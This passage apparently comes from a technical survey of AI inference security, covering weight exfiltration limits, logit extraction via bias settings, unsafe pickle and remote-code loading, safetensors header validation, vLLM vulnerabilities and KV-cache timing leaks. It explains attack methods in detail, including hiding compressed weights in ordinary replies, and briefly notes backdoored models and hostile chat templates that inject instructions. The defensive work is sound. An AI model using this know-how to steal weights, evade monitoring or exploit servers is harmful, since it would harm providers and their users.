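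Withholding log-probabilities is not enough to protect the logits, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token and calculate the logits from the biases at which the output changes. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack, and recovered 18 bits of precision instead of 23. Carlini and colleagues also attacked a deliberately restrictive interface that returned a single log-probability and allowed only two bias values, and it still leaked about six bits per logit. Removing the bias setting entirely defeats every attack in the paper, though the researchers suspected that other settings, such as temperature, could also leak logits.

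### Limits on outbound data

Someone who breaks into the inference server can copy the whole file of weights without making millions of queries. One response is to let as few programs as possible access the file. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that applications reach a model only through a narrow, hardened interface with built-in defences against theft. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and puts the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connection. The enclave contains only systems that need the weights directly, for example to train or run the model, and these systems run only code that the organisation has tested and signed.

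The draft also physically limits the rate at which data can leave the enclave, in case everything else fails. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, however they got in. The device that enforces the limit only has to count bits, cover every way out and stay beyond the attacker's control, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic uses limits of this kind.

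Limiting outbound bandwidth works because model weights are much larger than text. A 1-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it out takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, during which the defender may notice.

A popular service would struggle to stay under a limit that low. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, 1 megabit per second is enough for 360,000 users. A service with 100 million users would send out 1 terabyte, the size of the model, every eight hours. Compressing the text helps, because ordinary language shrinks more than weights usually do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests having the most capable models send out only very short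 answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply.

Thiergart and colleagues intend their enclave for a different use, an AI company's internal research, so it doesn't have to serve the public. But anything too big for their limit has to leave on encrypted physical media, and training one model across several sites may become infeasible. The draft lists this as an open question.

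### Compression, smaller copies and ordinary traffic

The 93-day estimate assumes that the thief needs every bit, but providers often run models at a half or a quarter of their original size to save money. At a quarter, the theft would take 23 days. A thief can compress the model much further, because they can repair the stolen copy before using it. Brown and colleagues group the weights, replace each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns, and later retrain the damaged model.

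Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model that normally uses 16 bits per parameter. At 1.15 bits per parameter, after retraining on a billion tokens (about 0.01% of the original training data), it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% for the original. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4%. The larger Qwen2-7B fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, although it had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues suspect that very large models compress more easily, perhaps to 0.1 bits per parameter. They base this on how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B match the originals, and did not fully test how well the compressed model works. A reduction of about 14 times therefore has good support for one small model, but larger reductions are much less certain.

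Brown and colleagues then estimate how long a theft would take if the defender inspects all outgoing traffic and the thief has to hide the weights in normal replies. The thief controls the server and many customer accounts, and the accounts collect the replies. The time in days is

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*),

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts and *s* is the fraction of each reply that can carry hidden data. For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters they take *M* as 2.88 × 10¹³ and *c* as 1/32. They allow up to 200,000 accounts and let up to a tenth of each reply carry hidden data. At those upper limits, the formula gives the following times.

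| What users receive | Bits per user per day | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 12.24 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 242.64 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief succeeds over *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*. With *p* at 0.1%, compression raises the thief's chance in the text-only case from about 0.2% to 83%. These numbers favour the attacker, since 32-fold compression goes beyond the well-supported result and 200,000 fake accounts would be hard to run unnoticed. The formula also assumes that a faster theft is no easier to detect. In the table, though, the kind of output matters even more than compression. A provider that adds images and voice has to raise its limit to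 fit them.

Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the image and voice generators, with a strict limit on the text that passes between them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends letting messages leave the server only in answer to requests. This stops a hostile program on the server from sending data out unprompted, but a thief with fake accounts can supply the requests, so the paper also recommends identity checks on customers. Making the weights themselves harder to compress has achieved little so far. When Brown and colleagues retrained a model to do this, compressing it became only 3–10% more costly.

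*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that an attacker may be able to recreate a model even without its weights, by training another model on its replies, a process called distillation. The copies usually perform much worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues, and a model's refusals may keep its most dangerous abilities out of them. Limiting outbound data can slow distillation only by slowing the service, because the attacker collects replies that the provider means to send.

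## Loading model files from untrusted sources

Most organisations that run an open model download it from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. According to Zhou and colleagues, a supply-chain attacker, who controls one of these uploads, typically aims to take over the machine that loads the model or to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on) in the model itself. Checking the files can do a lot to protect the machine but almost nothing to protect against a backdoor.

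A model on a hub is a folder of files. One or more large files hold the weights as tensors, which are grids of numbers with a fixed shape. Smaller files hold the configuration, such as the number of layers, and the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. Some folders also contain Python code. The inference server reads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right size, then reads the tensors and copies them to the accelerators. These steps don't require the server to run untrusted code, but files in the traditional format can include code that runs when the server loads them.

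### Why a pickle file can run code

Python programs often save objects with a module named pickle, and PyTorch, a library for building and running models, uses it by default to save weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most instructions build simple data such as numbers, strings and lists. But Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the format also has instructions that look up a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. An attacker can use these instructions to call a function that runs shell commands. The commands run while the file is still loading, and the rest of the file can contain genuine weights, so the model may work normally afterwards.

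Attackers have used this for years. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) cites a 2024 scan in which the MalHug detector identified 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a pickle-based model, goober2, that tried to give a remote machine a command line on the victim's computer. It apparently came from a South Korean research network, so security researchers rather than criminals may have made it.

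PyTorch 1.13 added a restricted mode that refuses any function outside a short list. This is much safer than the full interpreter, but the code that reads the file is still complicated. A 2025 advisory, CVE-2025-32434, describes how a crafted file could run code even in the restricted mode of PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier.

### Formats that hold only data

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to execute. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies that the file begins with eight bytes giving the length of a header. The header is JSON, a common text format for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the tensors' numbers. The documentation compares the library's roughly 400 lines of code with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format. The 400 figure is out of date, since the main source file, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, has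 almost 900 lines, many of them comments, before its tests, but the library is still far smaller than HDF5's. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) accepted safetensors as a hosted project in April 2026.

GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, is also data-only but puts more into one file. *File Formats*, a set of study notes, describes a 24-byte header that gives the number of tensors and metadata entries. After the header come typed metadata, including the tokenizer and the architecture's name, then a list of tensors, and finally the tensors' values. A GGUF reader therefore has to parse more kinds of input correctly.

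Converting an old pickle file to safetensors can itself run hostile code, because the converter has to read the pickle first. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues found in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023) that the library's own conversion script used PyTorch's unrestricted mode. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, but the script could still run hostile code if the user agreed. An operator who has to convert an untrusted pickle file should use an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

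### Code that comes with the model

A weight file does not specify how to combine its numbers, so running a model also requires code. Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, contains the code for common designs, but a model with a new design often comes with its own Python files. If the user sets an option named trust_remote_code, the library downloads those files and runs them with all the permissions of the loading process. Storing the weights as safetensors does not protect against this, because the code is in separate files in the same folder.

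Siddiq and colleagues measured how common this is on five hosting platforms. They counted a repository (one model's folder) if its tags mentioned custom code or if it contained files with certain names, such as hubconf.py. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. In total, they found 46,097 repositories, which the paper rounds to about 45,000, containing 128,487 Python files. They traced function calls from the files that start the loading and kept the 67,009 files that loading could reach. They then used Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL to look for weaknesses in the source code, and YARA to look for known traces of malware.

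| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Of these, flagged by Bandit | Of these, flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% |

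Most of the alerts are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts concerned assert statements, which check assumptions and can be switched off in Python. Another 11% concerned hard-coded passwords, but Bandit treats any variable with "token" in its name as a possible password, and code for language models often uses "token" to mean a piece of text. Semgrep found the more serious weaknesses. Of those it classified on Hugging Face, 65% involved unsafe loading of saved objects, mostly through pickle, and 19% involved executing text as code. A model's custom code can therefore load pickle files even if its weights are stored in another format.

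The study did not confirm any malware. YARA matched files in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format, and many others were for signs that a program checks whether it is running in a virtual machine. The paper describes these checks as malicious code in its conclusion, but describes such matches only as indicators in its results section. The 46,097 repositories are best read as places where an attacker could put code rather than as attacks.

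Scanning would not reliably find such an attack. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning. Its tools include PickleScan, which it developed with Microsoft to find dangerous pickle instructions. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan and three similar tools on their collection, and none flagged any of the code that runs on loading. This is weak evidence that the code is clean, because the tools mainly inspect saved model files. Scanners also look for known patterns, and an attacker can delay the harmful step or skip it when the program seems to be under examination. The scan starts only after the upload, so someone may load a malicious model before the result appears. None of the platforms runs custom code in a full sandbox during loading.

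Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions. Many developers thought trust_remote_code only let the library read metadata. Operators who need custom code can review it, pin it to an exact revision and run it without network access, but they first have to know that the setting allows code to run.

Chat templates are a less obvious way for a model file to run commands on the server. A template turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads, with markers between the system prompt and the messages. Many models include one written in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions. If the server renders the template without restrictions, an expression in it can reach Python's own functions and run commands. The Python package llama-cpp-python had this flaw until 2024 (CVE-2024-34359), and a template in a GGUF file could exploit it even though the GGUF format holds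 only data. A restricted renderer blocks the commands, but a hostile template can still add instructions to every conversation, so the operator should read it as carefully as the system prompt.

### Validating a safetensors header

The remaining route is a bug in the code that reads the file. In languages such as C and C++, a wrong size can make a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved, and an attacker can sometimes use that to run code. The loader must therefore check every number in the header against the others and the file's actual length. The source code on docs.rs makes these checks in roughly the following order.

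1. Read the first eight bytes as the header length, *N*. Reject the file if it has fewer than eight bytes, if *N* exceeds 100,000,000, or if the header would run past the end of the file.
2. Parse the header as JSON and reject anything malformed.
3. Sort the tensors by position. The first must start at byte 0 of the data, and each later one must start exactly where the previous one ends. This rules out both overlaps and gaps.
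4. For each tensor, multiply the dimensions together and then by the number of bits per element. The result, divided by eight, must equal the tensor's end position minus its start.
5. Add eight, *N* and the end of the last tensor. The total must equal the length of the file.

Suppose a file holds one tensor, named w, of 4096 by 4096 16-bit numbers. The tensor has 16,777,216 elements of two bytes each, so it must occupy 33,554,432 bytes, from position 0 to position 33,554,432. The shortest header for it is 69 characters long, which the library pads with spaces to 72. The whole file must be 8 + 72 + 33,554,432 = 33,554,512 bytes long, and the loader rejects it if a single byte is missing or left over.

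Step 4 has a trap. A 64-bit integer can hold values only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and when a product is larger, ordinary arithmetic keeps just the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴. For a shape of 2³² by 2³²,

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≡ 0 (mod 2⁶⁴).

The computed size is then zero bytes. If the header also lists the tensor's start and end as 0, the two sizes agree and the tensor passes, although its shape implies 2⁶⁴ numbers, or about 37 billion gigabytes. Any later code that relies on the shape will try to read data that doesn't exist. The loader can prevent this by checking that *a* is no larger than (2⁶⁴ − 1)/*b*, rounded down, before multiplying *a* by *b*. Here the limit is 2³² − 1, so the loader rejects the file.

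The loader did not always make this test. Dahlgren and colleagues found the unchecked multiplication in March 2023, while auditing the library for the security firm Trail of Bits. They also found that the loader accepted extra data after the last tensor, so one file could be both a valid safetensors model and a valid model in another format, with different contents. Two programs could then load different models from the same file. None of the ten findings was of high severity, and Hugging Face resolved nine. It continued to allow empty tensors because PyTorch produces them. Banning them would have caught the 2³² by 2³² example, but not a shape whose product overflows to a small positive number.

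EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, but that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The audit took two person-weeks and covered one version of one library. Other reports describe flaws in that library, the format's reference implementation, or in separate programs that read safetensors files.

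| Report | Software | Reported flaw |
|---|---|---|
| *safetensors-poc* | The reference library | A second function still multiplies without a check, which can crash the program |
| *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp* | A separate C++ reader | An enormous shape wraps round to four elements and passes validation |
| *safetensors-cpp (syoyo)* | A newer C interface in the same project | The reader hands over a tensor that needs 4,000,000 bytes when the file has four |
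| *fastsafetensors header DoS* | A loader that vLLM and SGLang can use | An invalid number type crashes the loader |
| *Vulnerability Report* | The reference library | A header under the length limit can still list 100,000 tensors and slow the loader down |

These reports come from the people who say they found the flaws, so any severity ratings in them should be treated with caution. For instance, the unchecked function in *safetensors-poc* (Gachara, 2026) is a real inconsistency, visible in the published source. But the normal loader checks the multiplication first, so the flaw affects only programs that pass an untrusted shape directly to the function. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a more worrying flaw, because the overflowing file passes safetensors-cpp's own validation. However, the memory error occurred in a demonstration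 program that relied on the shape, and the reference loader rejected the same file. GGUF readers have to do the same arithmetic, and in June 2026 a contributor was still proposing overflow checks for the GGUF reader in Candle, Hugging Face's machine-learning library for Rust.

### Full recognition before use

The common remedy for these bugs is to check the whole input against an exact description of valid input, and reject it at the first mismatch, before any other code uses any part of it. Researchers in language-theoretic security, who treat handling hostile input as a parsing problem, call this full recognition before processing. The C interface in *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* breaks this rule by returning a tensor's data without comparing its shape with its size. The loader in *fastsafetensors header DoS* stops at the bad value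 but raises an error that nothing catches, so the server also has to keep running after it rejects a file. *Vulnerability Report* points out that the 100 MB limit does not cap the number of tensors, so the description should limit the work needed to process an input as well as the input's length.

The rule depends on everyone using the same description. JSON's standards do not settle what a reader should do when the same name appears twice. According to Dahlgren and colleagues, the reference library rejected a header with a duplicate name, Python's built-in reader kept the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language kept the first, so one file could yield two different models. The specification now forbids duplicate names, though by its own account some readers may not comply. It also requires the header to start with an opening brace, but that check is commented out in the source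 on docs.rs. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary layout, from which a tool could generate matching readers for many languages. Fuzzing can expose missing checks in such a reader, and if the reader is small, formal proof can show that no checks are missing.

Pickle cannot satisfy the rule in general, because a full pickle file is a program and no checker can predict what every program will do. The restricted mode limits the format so that a reader can check each instruction against a list.

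Validation has to cover the whole model folder, since a valid tensor may still have the wrong shape for the network in the configuration file. The files must also stay unchanged after the check. Loaders often map a file into memory instead of copying it, so another program with write access could change the header or the weights after validation. Even a complete check barely restricts the weights themselves, because Safetensors accepts any combination of values, including infinities and "not a number".

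### What hashes and signatures prove

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an operator who has the correct hash can detect any change to the file. The operator has to get the hash through a channel that the attacker does not control. If the hash is on the same web page as the model, an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the hash.

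A digital signature also lets users check a file's origin. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly those bytes. The signature should cover a list of hashes for every file in the folder, because signing the weights gives little protection if a template or Python file is unsigned. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool in 2025 that signs models this way.

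Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways to deliver hostile code, and signatures work differently against each.

- An attacker alters the files in transit or in a local cache. The signature no longer matches, so the operator detects the change.
- An attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account. The signature helps only if the signing key is somewhere the account cannot reach. An operator who has fixed the hash of an earlier version is safe either way until the next update.
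- An attacker copies a popular model, adds harmful code and publishes it under a new name. The attacker can sign it quite properly, and the operator has to notice that the signer is a stranger.

Hugging Face's verified badges have a similar limit, since they confirm which organisation owns an account and involve no security audit.

A valid signature is no evidence that the weights behave well. An attacker who poisons the training data can plant a backdoor before the publisher signs the model, and the publisher may sign it in good faith. Research that Siddiq and colleagues cite found that such backdoors can survive further training and compression. A backdoored model can have a correct header, no code and a genuine signature, and it will load without error.

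## The inference server and its many users

Once the loader has copied the weights to the accelerators, the inference server opens a network port and waits for requests. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names the parts that a request passes through. A request parser reads the prompt and its settings, a job manager schedules the work, and an input processor turns the text into tokens. A resource manager maintains the KV cache, and a communicator passes messages between machines. Servers that accept images or sound also fetch and decode them. An attacker who takes over the server at any of these stages may get the weights and every current customer's prompts.

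### Who can reach the server

Many operators leave their servers open to the internet. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, a search engine for machines on the internet, for the usual ports and page titles of 15 programs. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. Nearly half ran Ollama, a program for serving open models from one's own machine. Another 118,569 were chat pages and other user interfaces, and only 12,922 were inference engines such as vLLM. Over 40% of the services used plain HTTP, which lets anyone along the network route read the prompts.

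A service that anyone can reach may still require a password, so Hou and colleagues sampled services running each of 13 programs and sent them requests without credentials. The last column below shows the share of sampled services that answered, multiplied by the number of services found.

| Program | Services found | Sample | Answered without credentials | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80.47% | 125,000 |
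| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 0.52% | 200 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 13.98% | 3,400 |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 11.20% | 1,700 |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 16.22% | 1,600 |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 2.76% | 170 |

The same arithmetic for all 13 programs gives about 133,000 services that answer requests from strangers, and 94% of them run Ollama. In the Ollama sample, 57% answered requests to generate text and 28% answered requests to delete a model, though an answer does not prove that the operation would have succeeded. The count of 320,102 also overstates the number of separate operators, since 6,206 of the services shared one domain name and two network addresses. Some may have been honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do.

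In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a honeypot that imitates AI servers, and trace the exposure of such servers to defaults that assume a trusted network. According to them, Ollama initially accepts connections only from its own machine, although Hou and colleagues call it public by default. Ollama's instructions for serving several users tell the operator to make it listen on every network interface, and it does not ask for a password. Ray, a program that spreads work over many machines, has a control page without authentication because its designers expected a firewall around the cluster. Both choices are reasonable on a closed network, but a rented cloud machine with a public address may have no firewall unless the operator sets one up. Attackers exploited this gap in Ray in a campaign called ShadowRay.

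vLLM makes similar assumptions. The PyTorch library it uses for coordination can open a port on every network interface, even if the whole server runs on one machine. An optional second interface, gRPC, has no authentication or encryption at all. The documentation tells operators to block every incoming connection except those to the main API port. A safer default would be for the server to refuse to listen on a public address until the operator has set a credential.

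### Checking the key

The server first checks a request's API key, and vLLM's check has failed in two ways. OSV's *CVE-2025-59425*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one of them, a comparison that took longer the more characters of the key were correct. An attacker could measure the delay and work out the key one character at a time. For a 43-character key drawn from 64 symbols, this takes at most 64 × 43 = 2,752 different guesses instead of 64⁴³, although each guess must be repeated many times to separate the delay from network noise. The usual remedy is a comparison that takes the same time wherever the first mismatch occurs. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.11.0rc2.

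The second flaw came from two pieces of code that interpreted the same request differently. vLLM requires a key only for paths with certain prefixes. The key check took the path from a URL that a library had rebuilt partly from a header the caller controlled. The router, which chooses the operation to run, used the path in the request itself. A caller could therefore use the header to give the check a path that needed no key while the router ran a protected operation. GitHub's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026) rates the flaw critical and lists every version from 0.3.0 up to the fix in 0.22.0 as affected.

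Servers behind a standards-compliant proxy such as nginx were safe, which supports the earlier advice to put one in front of vLLM. A more basic fix would be for the server to require a key on every path except a short list of harmless ones, and to use the same parsed path for both the key check and routing. It could not then check a request against one path and route it to another.

### Small requests that cost a lot

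A caller with a valid key can still try to exhaust the server. The setting n sets how many separate replies vLLM generates for a prompt, and memory use and GPU time grow in proportion to n. The default maximum is 16,384. The vLLM project suggests a maximum of 64 or 128 for a public service.

Other requests are small when they arrive and expand later. Some callers send embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text or images inside a model, and can leave out the zeros to make them compact. The request includes the full size, so a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now checks that size against a limit of 2 GiB before it reserves any memory. The same rule applies to model files, but this data arrives thousands of times a minute.

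A proxy can enforce some of these limits before requests reach the server. *Inference Engines Are a Security Boundary* (Lin, 2026) cites a vLLM advisory about a flaw that let callers without a key stop the server by sending oversized headers. The advisory recommends upgrading or using a proxy with suitable limits. Lin writes for API7.ai, which sells gateways, but concedes that a gateway cannot repair a faulty parser behind it or recognise every small request that takes a lot of resources to serve.

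### Fetching images by address

When a server accepts images by web address, an attacker can supply the address of an internal service instead. This attack is called server-side request forgery. Internal services often don't require a password because their developers assume that only trusted machines can reach them. A common target is the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give a machine temporary credentials.

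GitHub's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) describes this flaw in vLLM. The server fetched from any host the caller named. Even if the caller never saw the content, delays and error messages could reveal which internal machines and ports existed. In llm-d, a system that coordinates several vLLM servers, an attacker could forge a request that reported false figures for KV cache use, causing the system to add or shut down servers wrongly. vLLM 0.11.0 fixed the flaw by adding an optional list of permitted domains.

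The list then failed twice. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that vLLM used two libraries to read the address, and that they interpreted a backslash differently. The check could see a permitted host while the download went to another. NVD's *CVE-2026-25960* describes the same disagreement in a second download function, which used yet another library. vLLM fixed that one in 0.17.0. (The two entries disagree about whether the earlier fix arrived in 0.14.1 or 0.15.1.)

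A server can remove this class of flaw by parsing the address once, rebuilding a clean address from the approved parts and passing only that to the download code. It also has to check every redirect, because a permitted site can forward the server to a forbidden one. vLLM has a setting that turns redirects off. A firewall that blocks connections from the server to internal addresses would limit the damage from a future parsing mistake, but its rules are hard to write if the server needs some internal services, a difficulty GitHub's advisory describes for llm-d. An operator can avoid this problem by giving the downloads to a separate program that can reach the internet but nothing internal. An even simpler option is for the application to fetch the image itself and send the bytes to the server.

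Operators have little time to install a fix. In April 2026, GitHub published an advisory about a request forgery vulnerability in LMDeploy, a model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sysdig, a security firm, saw the first attempt to exploit the vulnerability on its honeypots 12 hours and 31 minutes later. In one eight-minute session, the attacker used the image loader to probe the metadata service, two databases and an internal administration port.

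### Decoding what arrives

The server next turns the compressed file into pixels or sound samples. Media decoders are large programs, often written in C or C++, and prone to memory errors. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes two modest faults in this stage that are serious in combination. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned the decoder's error message to the caller, and the message included a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory so that attackers cannot predict their location. The leaked address cut the number of possible positions from about 4 billion to about 8. With that address, an attacker could exploit a memory error in a JPEG 2000 decoder to run code on the server.

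vLLM fixed this in version 0.14.1. Servers can avoid the first fault by sending callers a fixed message and keeping the details in a private log. To contain the second, an operator can run the decoder in a separate process with no access to the weights, the network or other requests, so that an attacker who takes it over gets only the image they sent. An operator who serves only text can turn media input off.

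Compressed files can also exhaust memory without any bug in the decoder. vLLM limits images to about 179 million pixels, and audio to a 25 MB file and ten minutes of sound. The duration limit is easy to evade because the decoder divides the number of samples by a sample rate it reads from the file, which an attacker can falsify. A file with 1.2 billion samples and a listed rate of 2.4 million per second appears to last 500 seconds, but at four bytes per sample it needs 4.8 GB. vLLM therefore also limits decoded audio to 256 MiB, whatever its apparent duration.

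### Sharing a batch

After decoding, the scheduler puts requests from several customers into one batch. A long request can slow down the others in its batch. Lin also cites a vLLM advisory about a more serious problem, an integer overflow that could mix up the results of different users' requests. A gateway that labels each request with its customer's name cannot prevent this, because the error occurs later, inside the engine. Lin recommends patching first, then deciding whether customers with strict requirements should share an engine or a GPU.

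Such errors are easy to miss. Liu and colleagues examined 929 bugs reported in five inference engines up to December 2024 and found that over 35% showed symptoms other than a crash. If a user receives another user's answer, it looks like ordinary text to every part of the server. The fuzzer GRIEF has found bugs that damage cache entries, and answers built from those entries may also look like ordinary text.

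### How a shared cache leaks prompts

The timing attack on a shared KV cache works because the server skips the part of a prompt that it has already processed. For a prompt of *n* tokens whose first *m* are already in the cache, the time to the first token is roughly

*t* = *a* + *b*(*n* − *m*),

where *a* is a fixed delay and *b* is the processing time per token. The caller knows *n* and can measure *t*. With some calibration they can therefore estimate *m*, which depends on what other people have recently sent.

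vLLM cites research in which this delay identified cached openings of only 8 tokens almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. This means that a randomly chosen cached request was faster than a randomly chosen uncached one 99% of the time.

Suppose a company's staff use a shared assistant with the standard prompt "Draft a dismissal letter for" followed by a name. A colleague who knows the prompt can send it with the name of each of the company's 500 employees and see which reply starts sooner than the others. Longer secrets also become easier to guess because the attacker can confirm one part before guessing the next. If a secret has four parts with 100 possibilities each, the attacker needs at most 400 guesses instead of 100 million.

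Attacks are harder in practice. The attacker's request has to reach the same machine as the victim's before the server discards the cached values, and other traffic disturbs the timing. Each guess also puts its own text in the cache, so repeating it immediately would produce a false match. These obstacles matter less for an attacker who can send many requests cheaply and already knows most of the prompt.

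Gu, Li and colleagues found this leak in commercial services when they audited 17 API providers in late 2024. They compared response times for prompts that should and should not have been in a cache, and detected caching at 8 providers, 7 of which shared the cache across users. By early 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both stated in their documentation that they did not share prompt caches between organisations.

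Separating the cache by organisation does not protect users of the same application from one another. The developer of the summarising assistant assumed that each of the provider's customers had a separate cache, but the developer is the customer, and all the assistant's users share the developer's account. One user could still time the assistant's replies to guess which web page another user had asked about. To prevent this, either the provider has to let the developer separate the cache by user, or the developer has to run its own server.

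### Separate caches or selective sharing

vLLM can separate users with a cache salt, a secret value that the application attaches to a request. The server divides a prompt into blocks and finds cached blocks by their hashes. With a salt *s* and blocks *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the hashes are

*h*₁ = *H*(*s*, *x*₁),  *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ).

Each block's hash depends on the previous one, so a different salt changes every hash, and two users with different salts never share cached blocks. The salt must be long and random, because an attacker who guesses it can still run the timing attack. vLLM recommends using 256 random bits rather than an account name. By default there is no salt, and all requests share one cache.

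A caller can give an image an identifier so that the server doesn't have to hash it again. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, the server uses the first image for both. The second caller then gets an answer about the first caller's image, which may reveal what is in it. The salt separates the cached prompt blocks, but the documentation lists two other media caches with the same problem and doesn't describe the salt as covering them. Applications should use random identifiers as well as the salt, or leave identifiers out and let the server hash the image.

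Separate caches take more memory and time than a shared one. The cache for one token takes 2*LKdw* bytes, where *L* is the number of layers, *K* the number of key-value heads (parallel parts of each layer), *d* the length of each head's list of numbers and *w* the bytes per number. The factor of 2 is for storing both a key and a value. With 32 layers, 8 heads, lists of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes, so a system prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 262 MB. If 200 users of one application share this cache, the server stores it once. If each user has a separate cache, the server stores up to 52 GB and has to process the same prompt 200 times.

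Separating users' caches wastes more computation when their prompts have more in common. Unrelated developers rarely use the same system prompt, so separating their caches wastes almost nothing. But the users of one application all start with the same long prompt, so separating their caches gives up most of the benefit of caching.

SafeKV, a research design, tries to keep both by examining the text behind each cache entry. Entries that look sensitive stay private to their user, and everyone can reuse the rest. This protects only what the detector recognises. A name or a card number is easy to spot, but in the dismissal example an innocent-looking sentence is sensitive because of who sent it. Per-user salts don't depend on such judgements. For medical or legal work they are worth the loss of sharing between users, while SafeKV makes more sense where prompts are mostly public text and memory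 is scarce.

An application could mark the end of its system prompt and have the server share everything before that point and nothing after it, without needing a detector. vLLM's salt cannot do this because it is added to the first block and so separates the entire prompt. Sharing the system prompt does no harm to users, but if the developer wants to keep it secret, people outside the application must not be able to probe it by timing requests.

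### Messages between the server's own processes

The engine exchanges requests, results and cached values with its workers, sometimes over a network. Developers tend to check these messages least, since they expect only their own programs to send them. Several inference servers read them with pickle, a Python format that can run code while it loads, so anyone who could connect to the internal port could run code on the server without a key. Oligo Security reported the pattern in 2025 and named it ShadowMQ after ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved. Developers had copied the same unsafe code between Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and other projects, so fixing it in one project did not fix the copies.

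A data-only message format removes the flaw itself, since the receiver has no instructions to follow. If all the processes run on one machine, listening only on its internal address keeps outsiders from reaching the port. If they run on several machines, an isolated network does the same, and the operator can add a separate encryption program in case someone on that network is eavesdropping.

vLLM stores compiled code and other reusable results in a cache directory and loads them without checking their integrity. Loading some of the file formats can run code, so anyone who can write to that directory can take control of the server.

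An attacker who takes over one worker can use the credentials stored there to reach other systems. When vLLM runs on several machines through Ray, it copies every environment variable from the main process to the workers, except for a short list of exclusions. Those variables often include passwords for cloud storage and model downloads. An operator can add names to the list, but any secret they forget still gets copied. It is safer to keep secrets out of the environment and have the main process read them from a protected file or a secrets manager when it needs them.

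## Protecting weights and user data from the machine's operator

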